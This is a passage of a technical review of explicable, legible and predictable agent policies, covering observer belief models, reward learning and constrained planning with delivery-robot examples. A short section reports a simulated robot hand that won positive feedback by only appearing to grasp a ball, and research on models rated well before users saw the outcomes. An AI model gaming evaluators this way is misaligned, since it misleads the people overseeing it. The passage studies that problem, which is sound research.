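This is the best evidence that the reversal can happen with real people, but it comes from two small groups, and the researchers checked the learned preference with only one question per person. The participants' belief was false only because the researchers had chosen the spilling probabilities. The rating model also makes the strong assumption that people expect the robot to pursue the same goals they have. The method could not represent someone who wants to arrive quickly but thinks the car is built to save energy.

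The main drawback of joint learning is ambiguity. A reward function is already hard to determine from ratings, and the method also has to learn a separate probability distribution for every state and action, 196 in all on the small grid. A belief that the ramp is slippery and a dislike of the ramp explain the observer's answers equally well. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that learning the transitions makes the problem worse, and they rely on prior assumptions to choose among the explanations. Their later expectation reward, which merges beliefs with preferences, is enough to match expectations, but it doesn't let the robot determine whether telling the observer that the ramp is safe would help.

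*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) reduces the ambiguity by first learning the person's believed transitions from behaviour on tasks with a known reward, then using them to infer an unknown reward.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs inside a single comparison. Their model scores a short piece of behaviour as

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

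where r is the person's reward and V is how well they think things will go from the final state, rightly or wrongly. They simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid. One of them falsely believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one, and therefore liked to see it in any corner. The model put this into V and recovered the same r for both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to get the error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, for a grid of only 25 squares. At ten seconds per answer, that is more than 40 hours of work. Comparing pieces of behaviour that end in the same state is quicker, because V then cancels out.

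People can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. In a well-known case, evaluators watching a video gave a simulated robot hand positive feedback because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour the person believed they saw, here grasping. They prove that this fully recovers the person's values if the person's beliefs vary enough. If an evaluator always believes that "arrived" and "arrived on time" go together, their feedback gives the value of the combination but not of each part. The work is theoretical and assumes the learner knows how the evaluator's beliefs arise.

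It may be simpler to correct the observer's belief before asking for feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback from a simulated evaluator, given either straight after the conversation or after the evaluator had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. In a study with 200 people, the two chatbots got nearly the same ratings straight after the conversation (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. For a robot, the equivalent is showing the observer a clean climb before asking about the ramp. The answers would then be better evidence of what the observer wants, but worse evidence of what an uninformed passer-by expects.

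### Expectations behind a reward function

People also write reward functions directly, and their beliefs affect what they write. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a reward function as a person's attempt to bring about some behaviour, and define success as achieving that behaviour. Their expectation set is a list of conditions, each with a set of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1. Each condition constrains how often the agent visits its states, with later visits counting for less. "Never slip" becomes (slipped states, =, 0) and "reach the door" becomes (door, >, 0).

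A person considers a reward function good enough if every policy they think it could produce meets all the conditions in their own model. The reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the agent's model breaks a condition. A person can therefore write a reward function they consider good enough and still get the wrong behaviour.

Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate this with two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state. If the person has confused the switches, any reward that looks right to them makes the agent press the wrong one. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that works in both models. However, their example depends on the person being able to reward only the pressing of a switch, because rewards belong to actions and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. A reward for arriving in the safe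 state would work in both models.

Their algorithm starts from the written reward and a known model of the person's beliefs, and assumes that the person expects optimal behaviour. Any state that no optimal policy visits in the person's model might be forbidden, and any state that every optimal policy visits might be a goal. The algorithm then looks for a policy that, in the agent's model, avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal. If it finds none, it asks the person about the states in conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?", and tries again. It searches by linear programming, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints. The published condition for goal states requires a visiting frequency of at least zero, which every policy satisfies, so a working version needs a small positive threshold.

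On five kinds of grid task with up to 144 squares, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A competing query method solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, ran in under a second but broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new algorithm broke none, and it is guaranteed to break none when the model of the person is right and the answers are correct. Both conditions held in the tests because the program looked up the answers.

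In the delivery robot example, the algorithm would never ask about the ramp. The best policy in the observer's model takes the corridor, so the algorithm treats every square of the ramp as possibly forbidden. The robot can avoid all of these squares and still reach the door, so the algorithm immediately returns the corridor policy. It is designed to satisfy the observer's expectations, with no limit on how much return it gives up to do so. Here it gives up a return of 3 because of a false belief that a single question might have exposed.

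Tulli and colleagues start from a set of possible observer models instead of assuming that the model is known. They collect the states that the agent could not avoid in at least one of these models, such as the tourist's river crossing. They question the observer only when the agent can't visit all of these states.

### A floor under the return

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, limit how far an agent may go to meet a mistaken expectation. They assume that the agent's model and the observer's model are both known. Among policies whose return in the agent's model is, from every state, at least a fraction δ of the best possible, they look for the one with the highest return in the observer's model. This limit makes sense only where the best return is positive. If the best return is −10 and δ is 0.9, the limit requires a return of at least −9, which no policy could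 reach.

One policy may be more expected from some states and another from others, so the solution is a Pareto set. A policy belongs to the set if no other allowed policy is at least as expected from every state and more expected from at least one. The exact search first discards any action that would break the limit on return even if the agent acted optimally afterwards. It then starts from the agent's best policy and changes one action at a time to one that is no better for the agent, abandoning a branch when the return falls below the limit. A greedy version looks for a single member of the set.

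In one test, an agent can walk safely beside a cliff, but the observer thinks the edge is slippery. The best return is 94 and the longest safe detour earns 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest a δ of about 0.957 (90/94). Agents within such limits moved away from the edge, but not as far as the observer expected. On a cliff with 16 squares where the agent can act, at δ = 0.90, the exact search evaluated about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes, while the greedy version evaluated 19 in about a second.

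The search considers only deterministic policies. At δ = 0.875 the floor is 14, so the delivery robot has to take the ramp every time, because the corridor earns only 13. At δ = 0.8 the floor is 12.8, and the robot always takes the corridor.

### Constraining a learned policy

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* brings this idea to reinforcement learning. Hanni and colleagues maximise the expectation reward subject to a minimum task return and a limit on each safety cost, such as the number of collisions. In the original method, an agent could make up for poor task performance by behaving more as the observer expects. The minimum return prevents this, and engineers can set it in the units of the task instead of tuning the weight λ.

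The search extends Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. It uses recent runs to estimate how a small change in the network's weights would affect the expectation reward, the task return and the safety cost. It then takes the step that raises the expectation reward most while keeping the predicted return above the floor, the predicted cost below the cap, and the new policy close to the old one. The policies must stay close because the predictions are accurate only for small changes.

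If following the expectation reward would break neither limit, the step follows it. Otherwise, the algorithm adjusts the step towards more return or less cost, just enough to stay within both limits. If an earlier step has already broken a limit, the algorithm temporarily ignores the expectation reward and moves back towards the allowed region. The new mathematical result is an exact solution for two limits at once.

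Let x be the share of runs in which the delivery robot takes the ramp. The average return is 16x + 13(1 − x), so a floor of 14 requires x to be at least 1/3. The expectation reward favours the corridor, so the robot takes the ramp on exactly one run in three. Hanni and colleagues had dropped the entropy bonus that rewarded randomness, but the floor makes the robot randomise anyway. The observer sees it change routes for no visible reason, and two runs in three earn 13, which is below the floor.

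Safety limits work the same way. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on the expected cost does not guarantee that any single run will stay within it. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may break stricter limits during and after training, and suggest adding a shield, a separate check that blocks unsafe actions.

The new method was tested in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with results averaged over three training runs. In the first task, the agent must reach a goal and stay out of hazardous areas. The observer doesn't know about the hazards but thinks some boxes on the way are fragile. An agent trained only on the task reward pushed a box aside. Agents trained on the expectation reward, alone or added to the task reward, avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. Agents trained with the new method avoided both.

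The safety result was expected, because none of the other agents had a safety cap. The method also scored higher on the expectation reward than the agent trained on that reward alone. Adding constraints can't raise the maximum, so the comparison agent must have stopped short of its best policy, and part of the difference comes from training rather than from the constraints.

The ablation, which removes parts of the method, is more informative because every version had the same kind of safety cap. The observer expected the agent to press two buttons on its way to the goal, but the task reward penalised moving away from the goal. Without the floor, the agent pressed both buttons and earned a poor task return. When the researchers added the task reward to the objective instead, the agent pressed the nearer button but wandered. With the floor, it pressed the nearer button and went to the goal.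 The floor worked as intended, though the agent met only half of the observer's expectations.

In the last trial, a robot arm passed a cup to a person at a dining table. The person expected the cup close by, but a glass stood in the way. The arm's own best policy put the cup beside the glass, and the policy that followed only the person's expectation knocked the glass over (an empty bottle stood in for the glass). The new method gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup near the person. The version without the floor used extra movements to pick up the glass and move it first.

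Hanni and colleagues assumed the expectation reward instead of learning it from people, and nobody rated the resulting behaviour. The three tests therefore support only the claim that the search can satisfy a given expectation reward within given limits. They provide no evidence that people find the behaviour more expected.

### When the engineers are wrong

One objection is that the engineers who write the limits can have false beliefs too. Suppose the observer is right that the ramp causes a slip half the time. A planner that models the ramp as safe would value it at 16. With a floor of 14, it would send the robot up the ramp on every run, and the actual average return would be 11. The robot would have done better by following the observer's expectation.

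The learning version is less exposed to this mistake because it measures the return on the robot's own runs. The ramp would average 11 and the corridor 13, so no policy could reach 14. Updates would keep favoring a higher return, which leads to the corridor. The robot loses this protection if it trains in a simulator with the wrong friction. Errors in a learner's model can also distort what it learns from people. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies agents that can't see the whole state, and finds that such errors add to the error in the learned reward that comes from having too few comparisons.

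Experience can't correct the rewards and costs themselves. In the first Safety-Gym task, the observer is assumed to be mistaken, but the observer also thinks the boxes are fragile, and the task reward doesn't account for them. If the boxes are fragile, the engineers left something out of the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite earlier research showing that people often write rewards that don't produce what they want.

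The objection is therefore stronger for values than for physical facts. Engineers can measure how slippery a ramp is and usually know more about it than a passer-by, but they have no such advantage in knowing what people nearby care about. People can at least inspect an explicit floor or cap, which they can't do with a false belief inside a learned expectation reward. But neither safe explicable method consults the observer when a limit overrides their expectation, which is when a question like Mechergui and Sreedharan's would be most useful.

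## Legible policies: letting an observer tell the goal

Explicability assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. But a person who meets a delivery robot in a lobby may have to infer its goal from the way it moves. A policy is legible if its actions let the observer do this quickly. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced the idea for robot arms in 2013. As Faria, Melo and Paiva explain in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), a legible movement must distinguish the real goal from the others the agent might have, but it need not be efficient.

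### Inferring the goal from an action

Most of this work shares one model of the observer, which Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, set out for Markov decision processes. The observer has a list of candidate goals and gives each goal g a prior probability b(g). They assume that an agent with goal g follows a near-optimal policy for it:

π_g(a | s) ∝ exp( β · Q_g(s, a) )

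Here Q_g(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally for g, and β sets how reliably the agent picks its best action. After seeing an action, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

b′(g) = π_g(a | s) · b(g) / Σ_h π_h(a | s) · b(h)

Miura and Zilberstein point to earlier experiments in which these probabilities agreed with people's average ratings of the possible goals.

Suppose the delivery robot is crossing a lobby, and the observer thinks the office and the archive are equally likely destinations. The best route to either begins straight ahead.

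| Step | Probability if going to the office | Probability if going to the archive | Belief in the office afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| left | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| right | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

The remaining 0.15 is the chance of standing still or turning back. The observer learns nothing from a step straight ahead. A step to the left raises the observer's belief that the goal is the office to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.025) = 0.86, and a second left step with the same probabilities would raise it to 0.97.

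The left step is legible, but an observer who knew that the robot was going to the office would still expect it to go straight on. A legible robot therefore steps left where an explicable one would go straight. With β = 1, these probabilities imply that stepping left reduces an office-bound robot's return by 0.51 (the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.3) and an archive-bound robot's by 2.30. The step is a good signal of the office goal because an archive-bound robot would lose much more return by taking it.

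### Planning with the observer's belief

Miura and Zilberstein's Legible MDP adds the observer's belief to the state. The reward at each step is minus the distance between that belief and the correct one, which gives the real goal probability 1. With Euclidean distance, the robot in the lobby earns −0.71 for going straight on and −0.20 for stepping left. Since these penalties add up over the steps, the robot gains by informing the observer early. Its best action depends on what the observer already believes, so once the observer is nearly sure of the goal, the robot has little reason to make further detours.

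The agent has to know the candidate goals, the observer's prior, β and the optimal values for every goal. The computation is heavy because different histories lead to different beliefs, so one position in the lobby becomes many states. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) gives approximate algorithms for the wider class of problems in which an agent plans around an observer's beliefs, including one that reduces computation by concentrating on promising states.

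A policy that maximises legibility alone can be arbitrarily bad at the task. In Miura and Zilberstein's driving example, a car accelerates towards a junction to show that it won't yield, and doesn't necessarily stop when the car ahead slows down. They therefore limit the return that the agent may lose. A limit on the whole run would require a linear program with variables for every reachable state, so they instead require each chosen action to be worth at most δ less than the best one. These losses add up, so ten steps that each lose 0.51 lose 5.1 in total. With δ = 1, a robot that receives a reward of −1 for every step could stand still indefinitely without breaking the limit.

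One test of legibility is a block-stacking task in which the agent must spell ARMS, but the observer thinks it may be spelling RAMS. The efficient first move is to take the S off the pile, but this fits both words. The legible policy instead starts by putting the R on the A, which makes RAMS harder to spell. A follow-up, *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), offers initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better.

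### A legible reward without a belief

Faria, Melo and Paiva's Policy Legible MDP, or PoL-MDP, leaves the observer's belief out of the state. The agent maximises a reward that is high for actions that suit the real goal and suit the others badly. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

r_leg(s, a) = exp( β · Q_n(s, a) ) / Σ_m exp( β · Q_m(s, a) )

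where n is the real goal and m runs over all the candidates. The method solves one ordinary decision problem for each goal to get the Q-values, then one more with the legible reward. With six goals, that makes seven problems. Faria and colleagues report that it is faster than other current approaches and just as legible.

The simplification has two side effects. First, the agent has no record of what the observer has already seen, so after two left steps, with the observer 97% sure of the office, it would still earn more by stepping left than by going straight on. Second, the formula compares the values of the goals instead of the probabilities of the actions. The two comparisons agree in the lobby if the office and the archive are worth the same from there. But if the office is much closer, so that going straight on is worth 16 for the office and 10 for the archive, an archive-bound robot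 would earn only 0.002 for that step (at β = 1), although Bayes' rule treats the step as neutral. This pushes the agent away from places near other goals. In Faria and colleagues' example of an agent picking up a gold apple, the legible route keeps as far as possible from the other apples.

Liu and colleagues add that it is hard to guarantee that a PoL-MDP agent will reach its goal, because the task reward affects the agent only through the Q-values and the legible reward is positive wherever the agent goes.

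In their earlier work on PoL-MDP, Faria, Melo and Paiva also used legible policies as demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function from behaviour. The learner did better with these than with the usual demonstrations from an optimal policy. This makes sense because an action that is optimal under several rewards can't show which of them the demonstrator has. The advantage should hold only if the learner is choosing from a list of candidate rewards. A learner free to invent rewards could explain the left step with a reward that penalizes the middle of the lobby. In a user study from the same work, people watched a mobile robot follow a legible policy and tried to infer its goal.

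### Adjusting a trained policy

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, start from policies that have already been trained by Q-learning, one for each thing the agent might be doing. They leave the training alone and change only the choice of action:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · log P(true policy | s, a)

The last term is the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives the correct policy after seeing the action. In the lobby it is −0.69 for going straight and −0.15 for stepping left, a difference of 0.54. Stepping left loses 0.51 of return, so the robot steps left when α is above about 0.95.

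The method needs a Q-function for every candidate policy and must evaluate all of them at every step. The penalty depends only on what the current action reveals, so the agent doesn't consider that a neutral step might lead to a state where it could signal with little loss of reward. But the method doesn't need goals, so it also works for policies that run indefinitely.

In the main experiment, a deep Q-network steers an agent through a tunnel with patches of four colours. The agent earns 1 for each cell of its target colour and loses 10 for hitting an obstacle. The observer has to tell which colour the agent is collecting.

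| α | Legibility | Share of own colour collected | Share of other colours collected | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% |

Legibility is the average probability that the observer model assigns to the right policy after one step. Random guessing among the four colours would score 0.25. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent performs noticeably worse only at high α. But at α = 0.1, collisions rose from 1% of runs to 5%, while legibility was only 0.36. For a robot among people, that level of legibility would not justify the added collisions.

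The paper also says that the observer model used the greedy policy, which always takes the best action. If that were literally true, the observer would consider every detour impossible, and the penalty for it would be infinite. To produce the reported results, the observer model must have given other actions some probability.

The observer in these tests was a program with the same Q-function as the agent. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) reports a study that applies the same idea to a robot's speech, with people as observers. The robot announced actions from its plan one at a time, and participants guessed its goal. They guessed it much sooner when the robot began with the actions that the observer model rated most informative than when it announced them in plan order or in reverse. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly achieved the goal.

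### Adding a bonus during training

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, train a new policy by Q-learning and add a bonus for reducing the observer's uncertainty. The bonus is a weight times the fall in the entropy of the observer's belief at each step. To simulate the observer, the method needs an ordinary policy for each goal before training begins.

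One example is a maze with six exits, A to F. When the agent follows the ordinary policy to F, the simulated observer is likely to expect exit B around steps 7 to 9 and recognises F only at step 11. With the legible policy, the observer recognises F at step 8. This is a single run in a short demonstration paper, which reports that human evaluation confirmed the improvement but gives no figures.

Entropy measures how sure the observer is, but not whether they are correct. If the robot is going to the office, a step to the right misleads the observer, yet it reduces the entropy as much as a step to the left. Liu, Pan and colleagues instead reward a fall in the KL divergence between the observer's belief and the real goal. As printed, their divergence is infinite until the observer is certain of the real goal, because the true distribution gives the other goals probability zero. The reverse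 divergence, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the real goal, avoids this.

The table gives the signal that an office-bound robot receives in the lobby under each method, with all weights set to 1.

| Step | Legible MDP | PoL-MDP | Policy regularisation | Entropy bonus | KL bonus (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight on | −0.71 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
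| left | −0.20 | 0.86 | −0.15 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| right | −1.21 | 0.14 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −1.25 |

Both bonuses reward changes in the observer's belief, so without discounting each adds up to the net change in belief over the run. If the observer always knows the goal by the time the robot arrives, this total is the same on every route. The bonus can then change the best policy only through discounting, which makes early information worth slightly more than late information.

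An agent rewarded for changing the observer's belief might also go round in circles to collect bonuses. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that, to prevent this, the observer must hold the same belief whenever the agent is in the same state. An observer who remembers the whole run doesn't meet this condition. But because a KL divergence is never negative, the discounted bonuses can't add up to more than the weight times the initial divergence, however long the agent circles.

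### Legible leaders in teams

An agent that takes a detour to make its goal clear loses return, but its team may gain if a partner can act on the information. In an example from Liu, Pan and colleagues, a leader knows which exit two agents must reach and a follower has to infer it. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell exit B from exit C for the first five steps, and the pair needs 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the pair needs 16.

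In a maze with four exits, the legible team scored 0.89, against 0.54 for the best competing method. The competing methods had no component for recognising goals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legibility. Switching off only the legibility bonus is a better test. Without the bonus, the follower identified the exit in under 70% of runs instead of almost 100%, and took nearly half the run to do so instead of about a quarter. Raising the weight on legibility from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the follower's predictions but sharply reduced the team's reward.

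Faria and colleagues (2025) extend PoL-MDP to teams. They first train all the agents to perform the task well together, then hold the followers' policies fixed while the leader learns a legible one. They tested pairs on two tasks:

- Foraging: two agents must meet at each of six food items, in an order that only the leader knows. On grids of 10 × 10 and larger, the follower worked out the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner with a legible leader. The team finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two.
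- Pursuit: two hunters must catch seven prey that run away. On a 10 × 10 grid the legible team needed about 90 steps and the ordinary team 113. On the two larger grids there was no difference.

Faria and colleagues suggest that on a large grid, the prey have time to cluster while the leader is signalling. The followers in both studies were programs, and Faria and colleagues' follower inferred the goal by Bayes' rule. The results show that the benefits of legibility can make up for the time spent signalling when teammates reason roughly as the leader assumes.

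### Legible plans from ordinary planners

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, a paper they first presented at a workshop in 2021, need no Q-functions. Their planners are the classical kind, which work with symbolic models and deterministic actions, and only the observer is probabilistic. The method has three steps:

1. A planner generates up to 200 different plans for the real goal.
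2. For each beginning of each plan, the program estimates the observer's belief. For every candidate goal, it divides the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far. The closer this ratio is to 1, the more probable the goal.
3. The program picks the plan with the best average legibility, minus a penalty for length.

The second step is expensive. With 200 plans of 16 actions and four candidate goals, it calls the planner about 12,800 times.

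The planner and the observer can have different models of the task. In one example, a rescue robot knows where the obstacles are but its commander doesn't, so the robot judges legibility using the commander's map, which shows no obstacles.

Over nine planning domains, the most legible of 200 plans was 1.54 times as legible as the optimal plan and 2.09 times as long. A small length penalty reduced these ratios to 1.16 and 1.36, and a larger one removed nearly all the gain in legibility. Results varied greatly between domains. In a kitchen domain, when the observer saw every action, a plan 26% longer than the optimal one was 43% more legible. In a block-stacking domain, the legible plans were more than six times as long as the optimal ones because repeating some actions kept raising the legibility score.

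### When the goal is not on the list

All these methods assume that the observer's list contains the real goal and that the observer knows a good policy for every goal on it. Miura and Zilberstein make the first assumption explicit for one of their results, which requires every candidate goal to have a prior probability above zero. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the observer sees.

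Suppose the robot is going to a kitchen beyond the office, but the observer hasn't considered the kitchen as a possible goal. Two steps to the left make the observer 97% sure that the robot is going to the office. If the robot then passes the office door, an action that is equally unlikely under both goals the observer is considering, the observer stays 97% sure of the wrong goal.

When the robot's goal, the kitchen, is missing from the observer's list, the methods behave very differently from one another if the robot knows which goals are on the list. In the Legible MDP, the distance between the observer's belief and the truth is 1.22 when the observer is undecided between office and archive, and 1.41 when they are sure of one. The robot therefore does best by keeping the observer undecided, which is reasonable. Policy regularisation fails because it takes the logarithm of zero for every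 action. The entropy bonus rewards the robot for convincing the observer that it is going to the office. If the robot doesn't know that the kitchen is missing, it sends signals the observer can't interpret, whichever method it uses.

A partial remedy is to let the observer suspect that the list is incomplete, as with the earlier "random agent" that might do anything. If this possibility has a prior of 0.1 and gives every action a probability of 0.25, the belief in the office is 0.74 after one left step. If the robot then does something that has a probability of only 0.02 under either listed goal, the belief in "something else" rises to 0.66. The observer still doesn't know about the kitchen, but can tell that the robot's goal is probably not on the list.

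The second condition, a good policy for each goal, fails when the observer is wrong about how the world works. This may or may not make the robot's goal harder to infer, as the ramp from the earlier example shows. Suppose the ramp and the corridor keep their values of 16 and 13 if the robot is going to the office, and are worth 10 and 13 if it is going to the archive. The observer still wrongly takes 5 off the ramp's value in both cases. If the robot climbs the ramp, its behaviour is inexplicable to the observer, who gave even an office-bound robot only a 12% chance of doing so. The behaviour is still highly legible, because the observer believes an archive-bound robot would almost never climb the ramp and is therefore 99.7% sure that the robot is going to the office.

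A robot that assumes the observer shares its model expects the corridor to make them 95% sure that its goal is the archive, so it would think it had made its goal clear and stop signalling. But the observer, who thinks that everyone avoids the ramp, is only 53% sure.

Persiani and Hellström's regularisation can use a separate Q-function for the observer, which would handle this case if the observer's beliefs were known, but they tested it only with one shared by the agent and the observer. Their planning experiments varied the observer only by hiding some of the actions and their details. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) likewise studies observers who miss part of what happens, which is an easier case than observers who see everything but misunderstand it.

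## Predictable policies, and one framework for all three properties

A policy is predictable if an observer who knows the goal can foresee the agent's next actions or states. An observer may have worked out that the delivery robot is going to the office and still not know which way it will go round the furniture.

### Counting wrong guesses

Early definitions judge whole trajectories. Dragan and colleagues treat a trajectory as more predictable the lower its cost, so the most predictable policy is the optimal one. Fisac and colleagues maximise the probability that an observer assigns to the rest of a plan after seeing its first few actions. Neither definition suits a random environment, where the agent can't commit to a whole trajectory in advance. *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Lemonnier and colleagues, 2024) instead has the observer guess one step at a time.

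Their observer works out the best actions for the task and guesses one of them, choosing at random if several are equally good. The agent's reward is

R(s, a) = P(the observer guesses a in state s) − 1

The new reward is 0 when the observer's guess is certain to be right and −1 when it is certain to be wrong. Without discounting, the total reward is minus the expected number of wrong guesses on the way to the goal. Since the guess depends only on the current state, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. A program solves the task once to find the observer's guesses, then again with the new reward.

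Suppose the office is three squares to the left and three ahead across an open room. There are 20 shortest routes, and a robot that picks at random between equally good steps causes 2.06 wrong guesses on average. If it goes left until it reaches the wall and then follows the wall, it causes 1.5, because the observer can predict every step once the robot is at the wall. In the mazes Lepers and colleagues tested, the predictable agent headed for a wall, and it sometimes took a longer route through a corridor to avoid a room.

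They also define a version in which the observer guesses the next state, but this can make the agent wait forever. Suppose an agent can either wait or try a door that opens one time in ten. The observer expects it to try the door and, because the door usually stays shut, to still be outside a moment later. An agent that waits forever never proves this guess wrong, while one that tries the door causes one wrong guess, when the door opens. Lepers and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the observer guesses actions, provided the observer sees everything and wrong guesses aren't discounted. Any loop that never reaches the goal contains a state where the observer expects the agent to leave the loop, so the agent causes a wrong guess each time it passes through that state. For state guesses, adding a small penalty per step solves the problem.

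### Predictability and randomness

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) defines predictability without an observer. Its agent maximises the task reward minus a multiple of the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state given the current one. The agent learns a transition model to estimate the entropy rate. This penalty works in the opposite direction to the entropy bonus in explicable policy search, which rewards random choices.

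A policy can satisfy one notion but not the other. A delivery robot that always takes the ramp has an entropy rate of zero, but an observer who expects it to take the corridor will guess its first move wrongly. The observer would presumably learn the route after a few deliveries, so low randomness matters more to people who see the agent often.

In a study by Lepers and colleagues, 20 people watched robots move through seven mazes and pressed an arrow key to guess each move. The analysis covers 19 of the participants. One robot chose randomly among shortest routes, one broke ties by a fixed order of directions, and one followed the predictable policy. The table shows the average number of wrong guesses about each robot in each maze, summed over the mazes.

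| Robot | Forecast by the observer model | People, all mazes | People, largest maze | People, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random among shortest routes | 28.6 | 32.1 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| Fixed order of directions | 23.9 | 17.2 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Predictable policy | 13.9 | 10.3 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

The published totals for people are 30.5, 16.4 and 9.7, about 5% lower, as if the researchers had divided by 20 participants instead of 19.

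People did much better with the fixed-order robot than the model had predicted. Lepers and colleagues conclude that people quickly learned the robot's bias. The program drew a new order for each maze, so people probably learned a more general habit of the robot's, such as going straight until something is in the way. Across the six smaller mazes, this robot's moves were slightly easier to guess than the predictable robot's. The predictable policy's advantage over it comes entirely from the largest maze, which Lepers and colleagues designed to make the bias less useful. The comparison with the random robot is more convincing, since people made fewer errors with the predictable policy in every maze.

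### The observer-aware decision process

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, describe several kinds of behaviour with one formalism, the observer-aware Markov decision process. It keeps the usual states, actions, transitions, discount factor and starting state, and adds:

- a set of types θ, which are the possibilities the observer considers, such as different goals or abilities;
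- a belief function B, which gives the observer's probabilities for the types after any history of states and actions;
- a reward R(s, a, b) that depends on the observer's belief b as well as on the state and action.

The Legible MDP is the case where the types are goals. In general, B can be any function, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly use the Bayesian update from the lobby example, now with transitions included:

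b′(θ) ∝ T̂(s′ | s, a, θ) · π̂(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

Here π̂ is the policy the observer expects from an agent of type θ, and T̂ gives the transitions they expect. If the observer expects the same transitions for every type, T̂ cancels out. If they can see the states but not the actions, they sum the right-hand side over all actions that might have led to s′.

Each property then corresponds to a choice of reward:

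| Property | What the observer is unsure about | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | the agent's goal | minus the distance from b to certainty about the real goal |
| Explicability | whether the agent has any of the expected goals or acts at random (type θ₀) | −b(θ₀) |
| Predictability | the next action or state | P(correct guess) − 1 |

The explicability reward is less strict than the KL-based score used in explicable policy search because the agent does not have to match how often the observer expects each route.

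Predictability doesn't fit the original formalism well, because a type can't change during a run. Miura and Zilberstein point out that each possible trajectory could have its own type, but four actions and ten steps would require more than a million types. Lepers and colleagues therefore replace the type with a target variable, such as the next action, that takes a new value at each step. Their version can't express legibility or explicability, where the unknown is fixed and hidden.

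### Why history matters

As in the Legible MDP, the best action depends on what the observer already believes, and therefore on the whole route so far. Value iteration calculates one value per state, so it works only if the state includes the observer's belief. The number of such beliefs the agent might reach can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Miura and Zilberstein study the question of whether any policy achieves at least a given value within a fixed number of steps. With a Bayesian observer, this problem is PSPACE-complete: it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. The memory is sufficient because a program can check the tree of possible outcomes branch by branch. (The result assumes that the reward itself doesn't take too much memory to calculate.)

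The proof that the problem is as hard as any in this class encodes a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers. Chance sets the "for all" variables and the agent sets the others. The observer's belief records every setting, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if the formula is true. The problem is hard because the belief serves as a memory of the whole run. A second proof shows that the problem is still NP-hard when the environment is deterministic and the agent must use a stationary policy, one that chooses actions based only on the current state.

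These are worst cases. In tests with a one-hour limit, an exact search solved some small problems but not others. A search based on simulated runs improved on the ordinary optimal policy in almost every problem, but it gives no guarantee after a limited number of runs.

The approximation algorithms of Miura and colleagues divide the observer's beliefs into a regular grid. Grid-VI performs value iteration over the grid, and Grid-RTDP uses estimates to update only the promising parts. Both have theoretical guarantees. Given the same time, Grid-RTDP performs about as well as the existing method, which has no guarantees. The grid can become large. For example, if beliefs are rounded to tenths, there are 66 possible beliefs about three goals and 3,003 about six, for every position of the robot.

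### Observers who see part of the scene

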